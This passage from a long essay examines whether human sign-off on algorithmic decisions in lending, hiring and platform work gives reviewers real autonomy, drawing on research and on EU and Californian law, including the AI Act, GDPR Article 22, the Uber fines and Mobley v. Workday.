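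If autonomy means moral accountability, the bank will name an owner for each decision and record her reasons. But Clare's name on the defaulted loans doesn't reveal the data fault, and the reasons she recorded may have come from the machine. In *Asking the right questions* (2025), Paula Subías-Beltrán and Irene Unceta try to spread responsibility more widely. Their framework connects design choices to effects on autonomy at each stage of a decision. According to Esade, it consists of 39 diagnostic questions and divides responsibility among managers, business teams, developers and designers. An earlier paper by Subías-Beltrán and other colleagues posed one question for each effect it identified across the stages of building a machine-learning system.

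This approach could help Clare, because someone else would have to answer for the data. But at half an hour per question, the bank could answer all 39 in about 20 hours without changing anything. Departments that share a question may also each assume that another has dealt with it. Subías-Beltrán and Unceta illustrate how organisations might apply the framework, which is a reason to try it but doesn't show that officers end up with more autonomy.

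A manager who cares most about dissent will set up channels for objections and protect the people who use them. García-Ruiz and Rocchi describe a channel that achieved little. In 2019, a group of German YouTubers formed FairTube with the backing of the union IG Metall and asked YouTube for contact with human managers and an appeals process under an independent board. YouTube agreed to talks but didn't change its system of coordination and rewards. Protection can achieve just as little, since the bank could adopt a rule against dismissing officers for overrides and Dina would still lose her bonus.

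### Whether AI makes organisations less rational

Jemielniak thinks the problem is more fundamental than badly chosen measures. He argues that AI often makes organisations less rational even when its predictions are more accurate. He takes rationality to include calculation, sensitivity to context, the ability to reframe a problem, and a willingness to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

Besides proxy optimization and automation bias, he blames decontextualization, in which a system treats a person as an instance of a category that may not fit. He cites American welfare systems that denied benefits to homeless people because the application form required a fixed address. He argues that the three mechanisms together suppress the reflexive judgement that would expose them, so an organisation gets precise answers and stops asking whether it has posed the right question. He adds that a score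 is harder to contest than a manager's opinion because it looks like a measurement rather than an argument people can answer.

In her published response, *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska accepts that these problems are real but objects to the comparison, because organisations without AI also suppress doubts. She cites research by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön on organisations that correct errors without questioning the norms behind them, and Diane Vaughan's study of how routines at NASA hid the danger that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In her view, the healthcare case is an argument for choosing better proxies and auditing them, not for allocating care without algorithms. She also points out that formal systems can make patterns of decisions visible and open to challenge.

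Jemielniak's cases show that AI can make an organisation less reflective, but Przegalinska is right that his claim that it frequently does so needs evidence about what the same organisations were like before they used AI. A bank whose officers had quietly turned away sole traders for decades might discover this only when it tested a model on its old records. Her reply is weaker on contestability, because a visible pattern helps only if somebody has the time and standing to challenge it. Neither article reports new data. A bank could get some evidence by counting how often it revised its lending criteria in the five years before and the five years after it introduced the model, though other market changes would complicate the comparison.

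### What people want to keep for themselves

Managers might avoid some of these failures by asking staff which decisions they want to keep. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI in their work and what they didn't want it to handle. The researchers extracted 1,535 statements about particular tasks from 448 developers' answers and placed each on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, AI does nothing. At the next four, in order, it makes suggestions, produces work that takes effect only once the developer approves it, acts unless the developer vetoes it, and acts alone.

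In 74 per cent of the statements, developers wanted AI to do no more than produce work for their approval. They were most restrictive about mentoring, communication, learning and design, where the typical developer wanted only suggestions. They were more willing to hand over testing and security checks.

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, while those who identified with a task were less willing to let AI act without their approval. Developers facing heavy demands were more willing to give up approval. One who loved coding said that "there is simply too much work to do". These associations were modest. If a developer had an even chance of letting AI produce the work, feeling one standard deviation more accountable would lower that chance to about 45 per cent. An even chance of letting AI act without approval would fall to about 44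 per cent with the same increase in identification with the task, and rise to about 55 per cent with the same increase in demands.

The researchers invited 8,000 developers, all at Microsoft, a company enthusiastic about AI, and the 448 who took part may not be typical even of developers there. The survey recorded what developers said they would accept. Three language models classified most of the responses, though human coders agreed closely with them on a sample.

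The result about workload gives managers a reason to be cautious about relying on such surveys. An overworked officer may say that she wants the model to decide, and the bank could then report that it had respected her wishes. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this kind of change in preference to the fable of the fox who decides he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach. The bank would do better to reduce her queue before asking what she wants.

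Choudhuri and colleagues suggest separating tedious work, which AI can take over with little loss, from difficult work that builds judgement. A target for files completed doesn't distinguish the two. They also warn against defining a job by what AI can't yet do, since each new model may be able to do more of it. The worker could end up as a "hollow orchestrator", who keeps her title and her veto but no longer understands what she approves. In their view, developers should be accountable for how they reviewed the work as well as for the finished product. A bank that applied this standard to Clare would find that she had reviewed her files properly.

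García-Ruiz and Rocchi focus on whether work is meaningful, which overlaps with autonomy but isn't the same. They follow the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who distinguished goods internal to an activity, such as excellence in nursing or farming, from external goods such as money and status. They argue that ratings and rankings push workers towards the external goods. To make work meaningful under algorithmic management, employers should let workers shape their own tasks, reward excellence as well as efficiency, and give colleagues chances to discuss what good work requires.

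They draw on Lindsey Cameron's research on drivers who work for apps. Some drivers treat each ride as a chance to look after a passenger, and raise their ratings from 4.8 to 4.9 even though they earn nothing extra for it. Others try to earn as much as possible per hour, keep their own accounts, and regard the algorithm as an opponent. The drivers who look after their passengers find meaning in the job even though an app assigns their rides. Beth might similarly take pride in explaining refusals kindly and helping applicants to try elsewhere. She could then report in a survey that she is satisfied with her job, although she still has no control over who gets a loan.

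### When the measures conflict

If a bank tries to satisfy all four conceptions, some of its measures will conflict. Compulsory practice without the model may improve officers' judgement, but it restricts their choice of method. Accountability and dissent conflict more sharply. Officers disagree more openly on an anonymous form, but an anonymous objector can't answer questions about her reasons, and the bank can't easily find out whether she had read the file.

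The Delft white paper describes three ways, besides setting minimums, for designers to handle such conflicts. They can look for the best overall balance, specify one of the values differently, or invent an arrangement that avoids the conflict. For instance, accountability requires an objector to be available to answer questions, but her supervisor doesn't need to know who she is. Someone outside the lending department could hold the names and pass questions and answers between the objector and the people who maintain the model.

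## What the law demands of the person who signs off

The law requires some of these arrangements, so a bank can't choose freely among them. In Europe, the main rules are the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a directive on platform work. California has a new law on automated discipline and dismissal, and an American court is hearing a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. These laws mainly protect the people whom decisions affect, and they give powers to the person who signs off for that purpose. Most of them assume something about what she needs for her signature to count, though none defines her autonomy.

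| Law | Latitude | Reflexivity | Accountability | Protected dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Partly | The organisation's | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision is to count as human | Partly | The organisation's | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | No | The organisation's | Yes |
| California's SB 947 | Power to block | Partly | The organisation's | Not clearly |
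| Discrimination law in *Mobley v. Workday* | No | No | Liability for firms | No |

In every row, an organisation answers to the authorities or the courts, but it may still blame its own employee for what she signed.

### The AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the firm that built the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training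 and authority" and to support them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that the European Parliament voted in June to postpone them for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring. The National Law Review reported in July that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

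Article 14 clearly requires latitude. Beth's software sends out the model's answer whatever she enters, so she couldn't oversee it in the Act's sense. The article also comes closer than most laws to requiring reflexivity, but it only requires that the system enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias. A provider might claim that a warning on the login page does this. The article doesn't address whether a year of recommendations has changed the overseer's values.

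Neither article mentions penalties for overriding a model. Dina loses part of her bonus each time she overrides the model, so a lawyer for her could reasonably argue that she lacks the "authority" or the support that Article 26 requires, but the text doesn't settle the question.

To test whether its officers can oversee the model, a bank could slip 50 closed files with wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the officers reverse. Training certificates and a screenshot of the override button are easy to produce as evidence of compliance, but they would not show that officers can oversee the model, given how rarely people in experiments reject wrong advice. An inspector would also want to know how long officers have for each file and how overrides affect their pay.

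The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes picking people out of a crowd by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it. If one checker would catch 20 per cent of false matches, two would catch 36 per cent, provided their mistakes were independent. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because the same blurred photograph would mislead both.

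### When a signature makes a decision human

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

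A bank might try to avoid all this by having an officer sign every refusal. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation" in 2019 and warned that rules written for purely automated decisions don't apply when a person rubber-stamps them. European data protection authorities had already tried to close this gap in guidelines on Article 22, under which a person's involvement counts only if it is more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

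The Dutch authority went further in a 2025 draft, which requires human assessors to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Without the words "when warranted", a bank could comply by setting a quota of overrides. A bank could better demonstrate compliance with a sample of verdicts that officers recorded before they saw the score, with a note of why they kept or changed each one.

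In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case much like the upholsterer's, in which a lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender decided. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Under this reasoning, an outside agency could be making the decision even though a bank's officer signed it. The court didn't say how much reliance is too much, and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions can't settle that on its own.

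Article 22 gives the upholsterer no right to contest a decision in which the officer took a meaningful part, so her involvement reduces his protection. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap. It entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even when a person made the decision. The bank owes him that explanation, so the explanation needn't come from the officer or include her own reasons.

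In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. According to PPC Land, the proposal would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that a firm may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The proposal was still pending in August 2026. If it becomes law, banks will have less reason to employ people merely to sign off on decisions, and perhaps also less reason to employ people who actually make them.

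### Uber's deactivated drivers

The Dutch cases against Uber concern drivers who lost access to the app and the income they earned through it. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered deactivations for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed them, but the court was not satisfied that this review was much more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached the decisions. *Uber fined €584,000 in robo-firing case for lack of transparency* reports that a judge later imposed the fine because Uber had not complied, and that this failure made it harder for drivers to challenge their dismissals.

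A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its practices between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains the reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently deactivated others for low ratings. The Dutch authority counted these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) adds that Uber breached Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR by failing to tell drivers properly that software made the decisions.

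Uber is appealing the fine. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The fine was for having no person involved, so it offers little guidance on how much a person must do. The 2023 ruling is more useful to someone in the credit officer's position, because Uber had reviewers in that case and still lost. If the appeal depends on whether staff reviewed the permanent deactivations, the court will need evidence about individual cases. It could ask who opened each driver's file, what that person could see, how long the review took, and whether anyone ever reinstated a driver whom the software had flagged.

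### Reviewers whom a platform may not punish

The Platform Work Directive contains the clearest protection for dissent. It applies to companies such as Uber that organise work through an app, so it doesn't cover the bank's officers. Article 10 requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. Those people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions". The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. If Dina reviewed drivers' accounts instead of loans, her lost bonuses would probably count as adverse treatment.

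The directive also requires a platform to evaluate, at least every two years, how its automated decisions affect workers, and to involve their representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can request a review, and the platform must reply to the request within two weeks.

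The directive does not require reviewers to examine their own reliance on the software. A well-trained reviewer with every protection could still approve each deactivation without reading the file.

An inspector could check the protection against reprisal by comparing the pay and promotions of reviewers who often override with those of reviewers who seldom do, but the numbers may be too small to prove much. If a platform picked four of its 20 reviewers at random for promotion in a year, there would be about a 28 per cent chance that none of them came from the five who override most. Written targets and supervisors' emails might be better evidence, as they may prove to be in the UnitedHealth case.

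Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and IO+ described them as still doing so in late August. A reviewer in a country that missed the deadline can't normally enforce the directive against a private company, because directives bind states rather than companies.

### Corroborating a dismissal in California

Suppose Dina, the credit officer, works in California, and her bank's dashboard ranks her as its slowest officer and recommends dismissing her. Her manager is now the person who signs off.

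GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) records that the governor approved the state's law on such decisions on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. According to SmarterArticles, which draws on law firms' readings of the law, an employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human reviewer corroborate its output with other information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer must disregard the output if the reviewer finds nothing to back it up, or concludes that it is wrong, misleading or incomplete.

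The manager can block the dashboard's recommendation, but the law gives him no say over what the dashboard measures. It also requires him to look at evidence, which is more than Article 14 requires of the credit officer. An analysis of the bill as it stood in June, written for the California Legislature, called this step an "independent investigation".

The weakness is that the manager is looking for support. Suppose Dina has had 12 monthly evaluations, and one evaluation in five contains a mild criticism even when the employee is good at her job. A manager who wants to corroborate the dashboard then has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one criticism. An employer would have better evidence of a real review if it recorded what the manager looked at, including anything in Dina's favour, and the cases in which he declined to corroborate the dashboard.

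California's SB 947 wouldn't necessarily have changed much at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore that SmarterArticles describes, even if it had applied there. About 300 of roughly 2,500 full-time workers lost their jobs for inefficiency in little over a year. A lawyer for the company wrote in 2018 that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that the system dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override it. Under SB 947, supervisors would have had to corroborate each recommendation, but they might have done so using records from the same tracking system.

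According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the law forbids employers to retaliate against employees who assert their rights under it. That would protect Dina if she asked for a description of the data behind her dismissal. It is less clear that the law would protect a manager who refused to corroborate, because he would be carrying out the bank's duty rather than asserting a right.

An earlier draft would have let workers sue. In the final version, the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation and other relief. If an employer wrongly dismissed 300 people and each dismissal counted as one violation, the penalty would be $150,000, which a large company might consider cheaper than 300 careful investigations.

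### Workday and the employer's final say

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023. As Montgomery describes it, Workday's defence is that its software only evaluates qualifications and that employers make the decisions. She contrasts this with a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot itself was responsible, whereas Workday places responsibility on the employers' staff. The Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

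Judge Rita Lin had already accepted that a vendor can share liability when employers delegate part of their hiring to its tools. HR Dive reported that in March 2026 she held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants. In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with one applicant's claim that the tools discriminated against her because of asthma and a history of cancer. She dismissed a claim of racial discrimination and a claim that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same procedures in its own hiring, HR Dive reported. In the latest reported ruling, from July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

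Many of the claims allege "disparate impact", which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anybody intended it to. These claims depend on how applicants fared, so the recruiter's autonomy is barely relevant. Even if she carefully examined every file she saw, the employer might still be liable for the applicants whom the software screened out before they reached her. Her autonomy matters more to Workday's defence that the employer decides. That may be true of the applicants on her shortlist, but it is much less convincing for those she never saw.

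The most relevant evidence is the rate at which the software rejected different groups, but it may be hard to get. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge refused in May to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The applicants can still try to calculate rejection rates from other records. A recruiter deciding whether to trust the software would also want to see the tests.

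### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green thinks many rules of this kind do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect, since they struggle to judge an algorithm's quality and to tell when to override it. He argues that the policies therefore give false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the systems' operators, in what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

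Green's criticism applies even when everyone acts in good faith. A city council that would never allow people to be jailed on a risk score alone might accept the score if a judge has the final say. If the judge can't detect the score's errors, the oversight rule has led the council to adopt something it would otherwise have rejected.

The legal scholar Antonio Aloisi, as summarised in Guillaud's *De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (2026), argues that such rules are popular anyway because an auditor can easily check whether a firm has appointed an overseer, whereas it is much harder to show that a system doesn't discriminate. Aloisi describes waiting at an airport after an airline's algorithm had sold more tickets than there were seats. Staff could only give the two free seats to the first two people on the list, whatever anyone's circumstances. Guillaud also cites Karen Yeung's qualification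 that an attendant is a reasonable safeguard for something simple, such as an automatic gate that sticks. The attendant can see that the gate is shut and that the passenger has a ticket, while a credit officer looking at a score has no such obvious evidence.

Defenders of oversight can reply that its purpose is to keep people accountable as well as to correct errors, which Aloisi himself accepts. A duty to review obliges a firm to say who reviewed a decision and what that person looked at, and this gives regulators and courts something to investigate. The Dutch authority could fine Uber because nobody had reviewed the deactivations, without having to prove that the software was wrong about any particular driver. Similarly, the surviving claims in the UnitedHealth case rest on a written promise that clinical staff would make the decisions.

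The reply is persuasive about organisations that leave people out altogether, but less so about those that have someone sign off. Montgomery points out that the record then shows that a person approved the decision, but not whether she had any practical alternative. The record may even help the firm by giving it someone to blame. To avoid that, the law would have to make someone with power over the system responsible for it, and require records of officers' time, information and incentives as well as their signatures.

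Green would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight they rely on works, before the public can review and approve the plan. He doesn't propose leaving machines unsupervised, and his proposal is compatible with keeping a duty to review for the sake of the records. It would mainly change what a firm may claim about its reviewers. If tests with closed files show that the bank's officers catch only a fifth of the model's errors, the bank should have to defend a system that lets the rest through.
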